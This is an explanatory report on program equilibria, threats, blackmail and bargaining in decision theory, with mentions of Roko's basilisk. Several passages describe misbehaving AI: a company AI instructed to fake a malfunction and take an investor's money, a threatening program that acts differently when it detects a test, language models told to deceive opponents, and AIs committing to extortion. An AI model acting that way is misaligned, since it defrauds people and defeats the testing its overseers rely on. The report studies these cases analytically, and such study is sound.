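Take a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2 | −1 |
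| You defect | 3 | 0 |

A player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other player does, so two players who choose their actions directly both defect and get 0. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) asked what happens if they submit programs instead. Suppose both submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each owner gets 2. If one owner submits a different program, the other owner's program defects, and the owner who switched gets at most 0.

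Neither owner can gain by switching programs, so the pair is a *program equilibrium*, a stable pair of programs that play a game for their owners and can read each other's code. The programs make promises credible. Each takes an action that lowers its owner's payoff by 1, but only for a program that will do the same.

Owners who follow causal decision theory can commit this way, because submitting a program causes the other program to read it and cooperate. Tennenholtz's pair is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the owners choose programs. If an owner could change her program after the other one had read it, she would switch to defecting and gain 1, but the rules don't allow this. Roko's AI can't commit this way, because its targets chose before it had any code for them to read.

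Tennenholtz's program recognizes only exact copies of itself. If another programmer has the same idea but writes it slightly differently, the two programs defect against each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

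Barasz and colleagues studied a more flexible program called FairBot. It searches for a proof, using the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only with programs that will cooperate in return.

It is hard to tell what two FairBots will do when they meet, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and that depends on what the other can prove. Both might find a proof and cooperate, but it seems just as consistent for both to fail to find one and defect.

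A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 settles the question. Suppose a system of axioms can prove, about some statement, "if this statement has a proof, then it is true". Then, by Löb's theorem, the system can prove the statement itself. In a sound system, every statement that has a proof is true, yet the system can prove this only about the statements it can prove anyway. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, points out that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case: if arithmetic could prove its own consistency, it could also prove a contradiction.

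If there is a proof in arithmetic that two FairBots cooperate with each other, both programs will find it and cooperate. This implication follows from their code and is itself provable in arithmetic. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore also provable that the two FairBots cooperate, so both find a proof and cooperate.

A real program can't search for proofs forever. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) shows that two FairBots defect if the limit on proof length is too small for them to finish any proof, but cooperate if it is large enough. The two programs don't need to be copies of each other, or even to be written in the same programming language.

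The action a program takes when it finds no proof matters a great deal. Consider a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. It sounds more trusting than FairBot, but two of them defect against each other, because Löb's theorem now lets them prove that they will. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) solved the open problem of what happens when this program meets FairBot. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout the code of either program gives the other. The same swap turns any proof about one program's action in this match into an equally long proof that the other takes the opposite action, so the two must act differently. Since no program can exploit FairBot, FairBot defects and the other program cooperates.

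FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, although it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but defects against programs that cooperate unconditionally. No program, including PrudentBot, can be the best against every opponent, because somebody can always write an opponent that punishes others for "any arbitrary feature of their code".

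### Cooperating on the strength of a simulation

Running a program is an easier way to find out what it will do. But if each program starts by simulating the other, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on, so neither ever acts.

Caspar Oesterheld's solution was a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what it does. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one program cooperates outright. The program simulating it copies that, and so on back to the top, so both players cooperate. Oesterheld (2022) states in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that this pair is also an equilibrium.

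If ε is 5%, a chain of simulations lasts 20 runs on average. Against an opponent that always defects, the program cooperates 5% of the time, so the opponent averages 0.15 instead of the 2 it would get by cooperating. A smaller ε lowers the defector's payoff but makes the chains longer. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* lists long running times as one of the method's drawbacks.

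Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, see two advantages in simulation. It treats programs that behave alike the same way, however they are written, and it works on opponents about which it may be impossible to prove anything, such as large neural networks. With three players, though, the number of simulations can grow without end. If each program simulates both of the others 95% of the time, each run starts 1.9 more on average. Cooper and colleagues prevent this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which limits in advance how deep the simulations go.

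The programs discussed so far only follow instructions chosen by their owners. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, consider AI agents that make their own choices after watching a simulation of themselves playing the game. If the simulated agents have no simulation to watch, the real agents can tell that they are real, so they defect. Suppose instead that the simulated agents also watch a simulation, and so on down, with a 1% chance at each level that no further simulation runs. An agent then can't tell whether it is real, and it is probably simulated. If it defects, the agents watching it may defect in response, and so on up to the real game. This gives even a causal decision theorist a reason to cooperate.

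The arrangement is equivalent to playing the same game repeatedly and has the same drawback, which is that one agent can use threats to exploit the other. For example, it can demand that the other let itself be exploited whenever the number of nested simulations is divisible by ten, and defect if the other refuses.

### Equilibria that rest on threats

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who punishes a defector by defecting also gets a better payoff. Threats in this report's sense are harder to make credible because carrying them out leaves the threatener worse off, as in the next game. In that game, the two sides act at the same time, and the threatener's payoff is listed first.

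| | Target pays | Target keeps the money |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener holds back | 30, −30 | 0, 0 |
| Threatener attacks | 10, −230 | −20, −200 |

The threatener always loses 20 by attacking, and the target always loses 30 by paying. So if they choose their actions directly, the threatener doesn't attack, the target doesn't pay, and both get 0.

Now suppose the two owners submit programs, and both submit the same file, which has instructions for each role. As the threatener, it holds back if the target has submitted the same file and attacks otherwise. As the target, it pays if the threatener has submitted the same file and keeps the money otherwise. So the target pays and the threatener holds back. Neither owner can gain by switching to another program. If the target's owner switches, the threatener attacks and the target gets −200 at best. If the threatener's owner switches to a program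 without the threat, the target keeps the money and the threatener gets at most 0.

Tennenholtz proved that something similar is possible in every game. He defined a player's "threat point" as the most that player can get when all the others try to keep the player's payoff as low as possible. Any outcome the players can reach by choosing independently, at random if necessary, is a program equilibrium if it gives each player at least their threat point. Game theorists call this a folk theorem, after similar results for repeated games.

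In the table, the threatener can hold the target down to −200, and the target can hold the threatener down to 0. If the threatener could choose how much to demand, any payment up to 200 could be an equilibrium. So could an arrangement in which the target always pays and the threatener still attacks 10% of the time. The threatener then gets 28 and the target gets −50, which is worse for both than payment without attacks. The peaceful outcome, in which nobody pays or attacks, is also an equilibrium. The folk theorem doesn't predict which of these will happen. Barasz and colleagues likewise note that in games with several ways to cooperate, players using programs like theirs still face a bargaining problem, with no guidance on how to resolve it.

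Simulation can support the same threat. Suppose the threatener's program holds back 5% of the time. The rest of the time, it simulates the target and attacks if the simulated target refuses to pay. A target that refuses then loses 190 on average, so its owner does better by submitting a program that pays.

Earlier, the case for punishing depended on p₁ − p₀, which is how much the threatener's real policy changes the chance of compliance. When the two sides submit the same file, that difference is as large as it can be, because the target's program pays if it reads the threat and keeps the money if it doesn't. The "no gain" reply also fails here, because it relied on the threatener reconsidering after a refusal, and a program, once running, doesn't reconsider unless it is coded to. The threat would still be worthless against a target whose program kept the money whatever it read, provided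 the threatener's owner knew this before submitting her own program.

### When one side can pay to simulate the other

Often only one agent can inspect the other, and doing so usually takes resources. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) describes an investor who has $100,000 and could let a company's AI manage it. If the AI is honest, she and the company make $25,000 each. But the company may have instructed it to fake a malfunction and take everything, in which case the company would make $150,000 and she would lose her $100,000. She expects to be cheated, so she doesn't invest, and neither side makes anything.

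Now the company shares enough code for her to simulate the AI for $7,000 and see what it will do. In equilibrium, she can't always simulate, because then the company would always be honest and she would be wasting her $7,000. She can't always trust it either, because then it would cheat. So she simulates five times out of six and otherwise trusts it without checking, while the company cheats 7% of the time. If the company cheats, it has a one in six chance of making $150,000, which is worth the same $25,000 on average as being honest. If she trusts it without checking, the 7% chance of losing $100,000 costs her an average of $7,000, exactly the price of a simulation. On average, she ends up $16,250 better off than if she had walked away, and the company $25,000 better off.

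If a simulation cost only $1,000, she would still simulate five times out of six, but the company would cheat only 1% of the time. Kovařík and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of games where lack of trust is the only obstacle to cooperation, cheap enough simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both sides. However, the two sides may not reach that equilibrium. If the investor is convinced the company will cheat, she has no reason to pay for a simulation, and she walks away as before.

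Simulation can also do harm. In another of their examples, two founders could build a successful business, and one would protect his share of the profits with a password. If the other could simulate him, she would learn the password and steal the money. He would foresee this and refuse to start the business, leaving both worse off.

Simulation can also encourage threats, because a threatener has a reason to adopt a harsh policy if the target will see it. Suppose that in the two-move game from earlier, the threatener is a program with a fixed policy and the target decides whether to simulate it. If somebody pays the target to simulate, it always will, so the threatener adopts a policy of punishing refusal, expecting the target to see it and comply. Kovařík and colleagues find that in games of this kind, subsidized simulation removes the equilibrium that the simulating player prefers, which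 here is the one where the target refuses and isn't punished. That equilibrium survives if the target has to pay to simulate, because the target then refuses without simulating and the threatener gains nothing by committing to punish.

These results assume that a player who simulates the other always makes the best response to what it sees. A threatener would have much less reason to adopt a harsh policy against a target known to refuse threats even when it believes them.

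### What each side has to verify

Reading another agent's program is useful only if the agent then runs that same program. Kovařík and colleagues warn that a player might hand over fake source code, or share the real code and change it afterwards. Barasz and colleagues regard the perfectly reliable exchange of code as the most obviously artificial part of their model.

Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side observes, and neither player randomizes between programs, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game. In the game with the payment of 30, the target could replace a program that pays with one that looks the same to the threatener's program but keeps the money. The threatener's program would still not carry out the threat, so the target would save 30 and the extortion would fail.

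The threatener has a different temptation, which is to replace its program with a lookalike that never attacks. It would lose nothing by this as long as the target paid, and would avoid losing 20 if a faulty target program refused. A target that can't rule out such a swap is in the same position as Roko's donors.

The part of the code that handles refusals matters most to the target, but it is also the hardest to observe, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. The target could watch the program extort money from a hundred others without ever seeing how it treats someone who refuses. To find out, the target has to test the program or analyse its code.

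Duclaux and colleagues point out that a program can behave differently in any situation the tester didn't try, so testing works only if the program can't tell a test from the real interaction. A threatener that could tell might attack in every simulation but never in reality. Kovařík and colleagues expect convincing simulations to become harder to build as AI agents grow more capable.

No procedure can verify the behaviour of every possible program, as Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*. Owners who want others to believe their promises can avoid this problem by writing programs that are easy to analyse. A threatener that attacks whenever it can't prove that its target will pay also gives targets a reason to be easy to analyse, but it will waste resources attacking those that meant to pay and were hard to understand.

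Partial knowledge of an opponent can sometimes be enough for cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues ran computer experiments in which eight programs played the prisoner's dilemma with incomplete information about their opponents. Each program cooperated if it was sufficiently confident that its opponent was one it would cooperate with. The researchers measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removed. When the programs required 80% confidence and learned about each other's behaviour, every equilibrium at 47% transparency was mutual defection. At 48% a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every population in their simulations evolved towards it. Programs that required only 50% confidence needed 14% transparency, but programs that required certainty needed full transparency. The exact thresholds depend on the eight programs, and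 the experiments don't show how much transparency a threat would need if carrying it out were costly.

### Language models that read each other's code

Researchers have begun to test whether language models can predict a program's behavior from its code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, collected 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They showed models each program's code and asked whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. To keep the models from relying on hints, the researchers removed the comments and, in the hardest version, replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

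OpenAI's o4-mini did best, answering 88% correctly when only the strategy names were disguised and 84% in the hardest version. Models made more mistakes on programs that used randomness. Newer models would probably score higher. But the test includes only one opponent, a very friendly one, and the target of a threat needs to know how a program treats someone who refuses.

In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages. At every stage, each copy wrote a new program, and the two programs then played either ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma or a game about collecting coins on a grid. From the second stage on, each copy could first read the program its opponent had used in the previous stage. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some copies to maximize their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and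 others to use deception where it helped. They ran each pairing ten times.

The models clearly reacted to each other's programs. Another model judged that only 9.9% of the later programs were unrelated to the opponent's previous one. Models instructed to deceive tried most often to exploit their opponents but did not score much better than those opponents. After the first stage, the programs themselves mostly stopped reading the opponent's code and responded to the opponent's past moves instead. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models settled on simple strategies that reward cooperation and punish defection.

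Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then calculated which kinds of model would spread if the more successful ones became more common. In the coin game, the plain score-maximizers took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest models and a population of deceptive models were both stable. Readable code did not ensure honesty, even though the experiment assumed that every model saw its opponent's real code. The experiment also did not test costly threats, because retaliating in the prisoner's dilemma raises a player's payoff in that round.

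Lin and colleagues had language models repeatedly rewrite their programs in response to each other's code, using the resulting scores and software tests as feedback. This worked well in several simple coordination games and in a task where agents gather food together. Players in such games mostly want the same thing, so they have little reason to threaten each other.

The agents in Roko's scenario don't exchange code. *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan, 2025) studies agents in that position, which have partly conflicting interests and can influence each other only through prediction. In a comment on related work, Chan observes that some recent models reason that a similar agent will probably choose as they do, which seems to help them avoid defecting against identical copies. Chan warns that this isn't enough when the models differ, because a model that simply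 expects others to reason as it does may cooperate with one that defects. Chan sees some evidence that GPT-5 is vulnerable to this. To cooperate safely, a model would also have to predict whether the particular model it is facing will cooperate, which may require much more advanced abilities.

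## Policies of refusing threats

A program that extorts money from other programs gains nothing from one that keeps its money no matter what it reads. People can adopt the same policy. A government that never pays ransoms, for example, hopes that kidnappers will look for victims elsewhere.

In the two-move game, a threatener that knows this target always refuses cannot gain by threatening it, and loses 20 if it has committed to punishing it. So it does better to leave the target alone.

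A target that refuses does worse if a threat comes anyway, getting −200 instead of −30. Let t₁ be the chance that somebody threatens a target known to give in, and t₀ the chance that somebody threatens one known to refuse. If threateners always carry out their threats, a target that gives in loses 30 × t₁ on average, and one that refuses loses 200 × t₀. Refusing is therefore better if t₀ is less than 15% of t₁. For example, a target should refuse if its reputation for refusing deters nine threateners in ten, but give in if it deters only eight in ten.

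### Mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a case in which the victim can't hope that the threat is a bluff. A blackmailer has information that would incriminate both herself and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She predicts perfectly how the victim would respond, and runs the program only if she expects payment. The victim now receives a letter saying that the program is running.

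Causal and evidential decision theorists both pay, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can foresee this, so she knows she can safely blackmail them. Before she made her prediction, either would have paid for a way to bind themselves to refuse.

A functional decision theorist refuses to pay even after receiving a blackmail letter. She reasons that someone who would pay gets a letter and loses $1,000, while someone who would refuse never gets one. If the blackmailer is infallible, she never has to refuse.

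Suppose instead that the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of the people who would refuse. A policy of refusing then loses 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, which is still less than $1,000. So the functional decision theorist refuses even though she knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will cost her a million dollars. If such mistakes happened more than 0.1% of the time, she would pay.

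The blackmailer gains $1,000 if the victim pays and loses $1,000,000 if the victim doesn't, so she should run the program only if she is more than 99.9% sure of being paid. Even a slight reputation for stubbornness on the victim's part would deter her.

Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a swindle that works only on evidential decision theorists. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He writes to her only if exactly one of two things holds: the rumour is false and she will respond by sending him $1,000, or the rumour is true and she won't. Once she has the letter, paying would be evidence that her house has no termites, so an evidential decision theorist pays. But paying doesn't affect whether the house has termites. If 10% of such houses have them, people who would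 pay lose an extra $900 on average, and people who would refuse lose nothing extra. Causal and functional decision theorists both refuse. The predictor isn't making a threat, since he harms nobody, but the case shows that an agent can be easy to exploit even without threats.

### Should you still refuse once the letter has arrived?

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, objects that this advice is insane. In his version of the case, a blackmailer offers to keep a secret that would ruin you in return for a single payment of $1. She is extremely good at predicting people, though not infallible, and you are certain that nothing like this will ever happen to you again. Schwarz says that of course you should pay. Blackmailers may avoid people who refuse, but this one has not avoided you: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits that this isn't much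 of an argument, because Yudkowsky and Soares have the opposite intuition and neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

They also argue that people who follow their theory end up better off. Schwarz replies that this depends on whom you compare. Suppose a million people would pay the mechanical blackmailer and a million would refuse. The payers lose $1,000 each. Of the refusers, 900 get a letter by mistake and lose $1,000,000 each, and the rest lose nothing. Schwarz accepts that the refusers do better on average. But he thinks it fairer to compare people who face the same choice, however they came to face it, and among those who get a letter, the payers do far better.

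A reader's comment under Schwarz's post quotes a reply by the LessWrong user dxu, who argued that you can't assume you are the real victim. The blackmailer must consider what you would do before deciding whether to write. If you are going to refuse, you are probably only the hypothetical person in her reasoning, and your refusal stops her from writing to the real one. Schwarz answered that he was sure he was real and that nothing he did could make him hypothetical. Dxu's reply has more force if the blackmailer makes her predictions by running conscious simulations, because you might be one of them. Even a causal decision theorist who cared about the original person would then have a reason to refuse. If she bases her predictions on your old letters instead, there is no simulation that you could be.

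Schwarz also doubts that the theory is well defined. To apply it, you have to suppose that a mathematical function gives an output it does not give, and by ordinary logic anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no general method for working out what would be different if the function gave another output, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

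Schwarz would rather change what the agent wants. Someone proud enough to prefer ruin to paying a blackmailer will refuse under causal decision theory too, and blackmailers who know this will leave him alone. In the two-move game, the target would have to value not giving in at more than 170, the difference between −30 and −200. This is the revenge motive that Robert Frank described, except that here the target has it. An observer couldn't tell the proud man from a functional decision theorist, since both refuse and both suffer if the blackmailer misjudges them. So Schwarz disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares mainly about which of these two agents is rational, and much less about what kind of person one should hope to be.

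The philosopher William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, makes the objection with a more extreme case. You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take that box. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, long dead, put the bomb there because she predicted you would take the right box. If she had predicted you would take the left box, she would have put no bomb in it. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever learn what you did.

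Under functional decision theory, you should take the left box, even though it contains the bomb. A policy of taking the left box saves you $100 and carries a one in a trillion trillion chance of death, a far smaller risk than people take when they cross a road to save a few dollars. MacAskill thinks this breaks a rule that any decision theory should respect: if you know exactly what each option will bring you, as you do here because you can see the bomb, you should choose the best one.

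Abram Demski, who works on these theories, replied beneath MacAskill's post that anyone who states a decision problem should also be able to say how people come to be in it. The description of this one implies that someone who would take the left box almost never sees a bomb there. Demski therefore judges the choice by the probabilities that held before you looked. On that view, if you find yourself facing the bomb, you are like a gambler who made an excellent bet and lost. Another reader pointed out that the answer depends on what the predictor was predicting. If she predicted only what you would do on seeing an empty left box, your response to a bomb had no effect on her, and you should take the right box under either theory. Similarly, refusing deters a blackmailer only if she cares what you would do after getting the letter.

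MacAskill suggests judging characters and acts separately, each by its effects, so it can be right to be someone who refuses blackmail even though the refusal itself is wrong. Parfit and Lewis had treated failed deterrence in much the same way. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* (2026) tries to reconcile the two sides. Both agree that you should bind yourself to refuse if you can do so before the blackmailer makes her prediction. The post therefore suggests making one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been best to have committed to. Refusing is then an act of loyalty to your earlier self, and nobody has to call it rational. One reason the post gives for choosing this over MacAskill's approach is that a character formed in advance may not suit situations that nobody foresaw.

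It leaves open whether people could keep such a commitment when their lives depended on it. This matters because a good predictor responds to what you would actually do with the letter in your hand, so making the commitment doesn't protect someone who would then lose their nerve.

The donor in Roko's post has an easier choice than the blackmail victim, because no program is running when she decides. Schwarz's argument gives her a reason to help the AI only if she thinks punishment is likely enough to pass her break-even point. If she doesn't, she can refuse without accepting anything that Schwarz or MacAskill rejects.

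### Giving in some of the time

Refusing outright is harsher than necessary when a small chance of refusal would deter the threat. It also loses deals when two people honestly disagree about what is fair. Suppose one player proposes how to split $10, and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. If the second player thinks $5 each is fair and rejects every lower offer, she gets nothing from a proposer who sincerely believes he deserves $6.

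Yudkowsky proposed that the responder reject low offers just often enough that they earn the proposer less than a fair offer would. If the proposer offers $4, he keeps $6 whenever she accepts. If she accepted with probability 5/6, he would get 5/6 × $6 = $5 on average, the same as from a fair offer. So she accepts slightly less often than 5/6 of the time.

| Offer to her | He keeps | She accepts just under | Her average |
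|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $5 | (always accepts) | $5.00 |
| $4 | $6 | 83.3% | $3.33 |
| $3 | $7 | 71.4% | $2.14 |
| $2 | $8 | 62.5% | $1.25 |
| $1 | $9 | 55.6% | $0.56 |

She still gets something from every offer, and he never gains by making a low one.

The method also works in a game of chicken. Suppose a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5, the one who swerves gets −1, and a crash is worth −100 to each. They could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which is worth 2 to each on average. If one driver announces that he will go straight regardless, the other can swerve with probability s. He then averages 5s − 100(1 − s), which is less than the 2 he would get from the coin toss if s is below 102/105, or about 97.1%. If she swerves 97% of the time, he averages 1.85 and she averages −3.97. Always swerving would give her −1 but make his announcement profitable, while never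 swerving would give her −100.

Both cases follow one formula. Let G be what the threatener gets if the target gives in, L what it gets if the target refuses and it carries out the threat, and F what it would have got without threatening. The threat is unprofitable if the target gives in with a probability below

(F − L) ÷ (G − L)

| Case | G | L | F | Give in less often than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
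| Mechanical blackmail | 1,000 | −1,000,000 | 0 | 99.9% |
| Chicken | 5 | −100 | 2 | 97.1% |
| Offer of $4 out of $10 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 83.3% |
| Two-move game | 100 | −20 | 0 | 16.7% |
| Two-move game, punishing costs 0.001 | 100 | −0.001 | 0 | 0.001% |

When carrying out a threat would be a disaster for the threatener, the target needs to refuse only occasionally to deter it. Partial refusal is almost no help against a threatener that loses practically nothing by punishing, since the target then has to refuse about 99,999 times in 100,000. A superintelligence that used a tiny fraction of its computing power to punish people would be a threatener of this kind.

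The target also has to know the threatener's payoffs. If she thinks punishing her would lower the threatener's payoff by 20 when the real loss is 1, she will give in too often and make the threat worthwhile. If she knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs, the safe policy is to refuse every time.

The responder does worse if the proposer can try again after each rejection and she judges each new offer by the table. He starts by offering $1 and adds $1 after each rejection, up to $5. His final offer of $5 is worth $5 to him. An offer of $4 is worth 5/6 × $6 + 1/6 × $5 = $5.83, because he can still offer $5 if she rejects it. Working backward in the same way, starting at $3 is worth $6.67, starting at $2 is worth $7.50, and starting at $1 is worth $8.33. So he gets $8.33 on average and she gets $1.67, although no single offer below $5 would have earned him more than $5 on average.

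She could announce that after one rejection she will consider only fair offers. He would then offer $1, and $5 if that failed, which would earn him an average of 5/9 × $9 + 4/9 × $5 = $7.22. To remove his advantage completely, she would have to turn down even a fair offer after rejecting a bad one. But people sometimes improve an offer for honest reasons, for example because another buyer has dropped out, and she would lose those deals. If she can tell which offer is his last, she could instead reject every earlier offer and use the table only for that one.

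### Bargaining rules that give less weight to threats

Even when randomizing works, it destroys value. A proposer and responder who disagree about whether $4 is a fair offer lose the whole $10 one time in six. Both would do better if they could agree in advance on a rule for dividing the gains, provided that the rule didn't reward whoever was better at hurting people.

Nash's rule rewards threats, since Ann gained an extra $20 by threatening Ben. So does the CoCo ("cooperative-competitive") value, a later rule for players who can pay each other. Suppose Ben has a field next to Ann's café. He can grow barley, which is worth 40 to him and nothing to her, or flowers, which are worth 30 to him and 50 to her because they attract customers. Flowers give the higher total, 80. The CoCo value splits this total equally, then shifts the shares by half the lead that one player would have if each tried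 only to get ahead of the other. In that contest Ben would grow barley and lead by 40, so he gets 40 + 20 = 60 and Ann gets 20.

Now Ben buys a noisy generator that would cost Ann 100 in lost business and cost him nothing to run. His lead in the contest rises to 140, so he gets 110 and Ann gets −30. He gains 50 without ever switching the generator on. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, the forum user Diffractor states the general rule that a new way to do $1,000 of harm at no cost to yourself should earn you $500. Everybody would therefore have an incentive to invent more harmful weapons.

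Diffractor attributes the problem to the imaginary contest. Ben would have no reason to run the generator if talks failed, so that possibility shouldn't affect what the two of them agree. The post suggests starting from what each side would really choose to do without a deal. But many games have several such fallbacks, and the players may disagree about which to use. A reader of the post questioned whether harsh fallbacks are unreal, since an agent that chooses whole policies could genuinely adopt the policy of running the generator.

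The same writer later proposed the ROSE value ("random-order surplus extraction"). Suppose only Ben has a decision to make. If he considered only his own payoff, he would grow barley and get 40. Ann pays him 10 to grow flowers instead, so he still gets 40, and she keeps 40. The generator makes no difference because it doesn't increase what Ben can get by acting only for himself. When several players have decisions to make, the calculation puts them in a random order, has those who go earlier pay the others just enough to persuade them, and averages the results over all possible orders.

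The ROSE value guarantees each player at least as much as they could secure alone, and the players' payoffs always add up to the highest possible total. It also stays the same if everyone gets buttons that destroy other people's payoffs, however powerful the buttons are.

But this protection covers only harm that the victim suffers no matter what they do. Suppose Ann can release beetles that eat barley but not flowers. If she goes first, she releases them, and Ben's best choice is to grow flowers for 30. She pays him nothing and gets 50. If Ben goes first, he plants barley and she has to buy him out as before, so each gets 40. The average is 45 for Ann and 35 for Ben, so Ann has gained 5 from a conditional threat. The write-up of the ROSE value admits that such gains are possible. Ordinary threats are more like the beetles than the generator, because they spare people who comply.

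But the damage is limited. If the beetles also ate Ben's house whenever he planted barley, Ann would still get only 45. The gain from a conditional threat depends on what the threatener can get out of it, not on how terrible the threat is, whereas under the CoCo value the threatener's gain keeps growing as the threat gets worse. The author later reported a candidate rule that avoids the problem, but much of it still had to be checked. These rules help only if both sides agree to use them.

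### Where a threat ends and an incentive begins

Anyone who refuses all threats has to be able to recognize one. A bank that will repossess your house if you stop paying your mortgage is acting in its own interest, even though its warning sounds like a threat. Selling the house recovers some of its money, so it would repossess even if you were known for never giving in, though it probably wouldn't have lent to you in the first place. Refusing to pay would only lose you the house. A blackmailer, by contrast, gains nothing by publishing the secret of someone who will never pay.

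This suggests testing whether the other side would be worse off for carrying out the harm than if it had never made the demand. The test matches the usual definition of a threat, but it gives some awkward results. Someone who turns down $2 of the $10 gives up $2 to discourage low offers. By this test he is making a threat, and a proposer who never gives in to threats should ignore it. If both refuse as they would refuse a blackmailer, neither gets any of the $10. Imprisoning a thief is also expensive, and governments do it partly to deter other thieves, but few people want burglars to treat the criminal law as extortion.

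Most people would agree that the responder is only insisting on a fair share, while a blackmailer demands more, but the payoffs alone don't determine what is fair. If two people are dividing apples, one may claim more because he is hungrier, and the other because she did more of the picking. They can't settle it by counting units of utility either, because doubling all of one person's utility numbers doesn't change what that person would choose.

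A threatener can also change how the test classifies it. Suppose a lender hires a debt collector who loves smashing cars. The collector loses nothing by smashing yours, so the test doesn't count him as threatening you, even though the lender chose him because debtors would fear him. To classify him correctly, you would have to know why he was hired. The same difficulty arises with refusals, since the refusal of Schwarz's proud man no longer counts as a sacrifice once he has come to enjoy it. An agent's history is often hard to find out, and the agent may have good reason to hide it.

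Theorists have not agreed on a formal definition that separates threats from ordinary incentives. Every proposed definition relies on information beyond the payoffs, such as a standard of fairness, a default action to measure harm against, or the reason an agent has its preferences.

### A threatener that adjusts

A target deciding whether to refuse may find it more useful to ask whether refusing would have made the demand less likely. A driver should swerve to avoid a boulder that happens to be rolling down a hill, because it would have rolled whether or not drivers swerve. If bandits roll boulders down the hill because drivers swerve, a policy of never swerving might eventually make the bandits stop.

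The arithmetic favours refusal only if the threatener adapts to the target's policy. The mechanical blackmailer does, since she writes only to people she expects to pay, and so does the greedy proposer, who makes fair offers once he sees that low ones don't work. But if a stubborn target has a reason to fix its policy and let the threatener adapt, the threatener has the same reason to fix its own policy and let the target adapt. Once the threatener has done so, t₀ equals t₁, and the target loses 200 each time it refuses, when it would have lost 30 by giving in.

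## Races to commit first

If a threatener and a target can each gain by fixing a policy and leaving the other to adapt, each has a reason to commit first. In a *commitment race*, each party gains by binding itself before it learns what the other has bound itself to. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, warned in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) that both might bind themselves while they still know too little to choose well.

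Kokotajlo had in mind agents that judge every act by its expected consequences, regardless of how they came to face their options. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they expect giving in to attract many more. When two of them play chicken, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins because the other sees this and swerves, but if both do it at the same moment, they crash.

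### Demanding 40 or 60

Suppose two AIs have to divide 100 units of a resource, and each can demand either 40 or 60. If both demand 40, they share the remaining 20 equally. If both demand 60, they fight and neither gets anything. The table gives your payoff.

| | Other demands 40 | Other demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| You demand 40 | 50 | 40 |
| You demand 60 | 60 | 0 |

An AI that learns its rival can no longer back down from demanding 60 should demand 40, because 40 is better than nothing. So an AI that binds itself to demanding 60 gets it if its rival finds out in time.

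Now suppose that neither AI can find out the other's demand before choosing its own. Let x be one AI's estimate of the chance that the other demands 60. Demanding 60 is worth 60 × (1 − x) on average, and demanding 40 is worth 50 × (1 − x) + 40 × x, so demanding 60 is better whenever x is below 20%. An AI that puts x at 10% expects 54 from demanding 60 and 49 from demanding 40, so it demands 60. If its rival makes the same estimate about it, both demand 60 and get nothing, even though both calculated correctly.

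Accurate beliefs wouldn't prevent every clash either. If each AI demands 60 in 20% of meetings, and each knows this about the other, neither can do better by changing its policy. But they still both demand 60 in one meeting out of 25.

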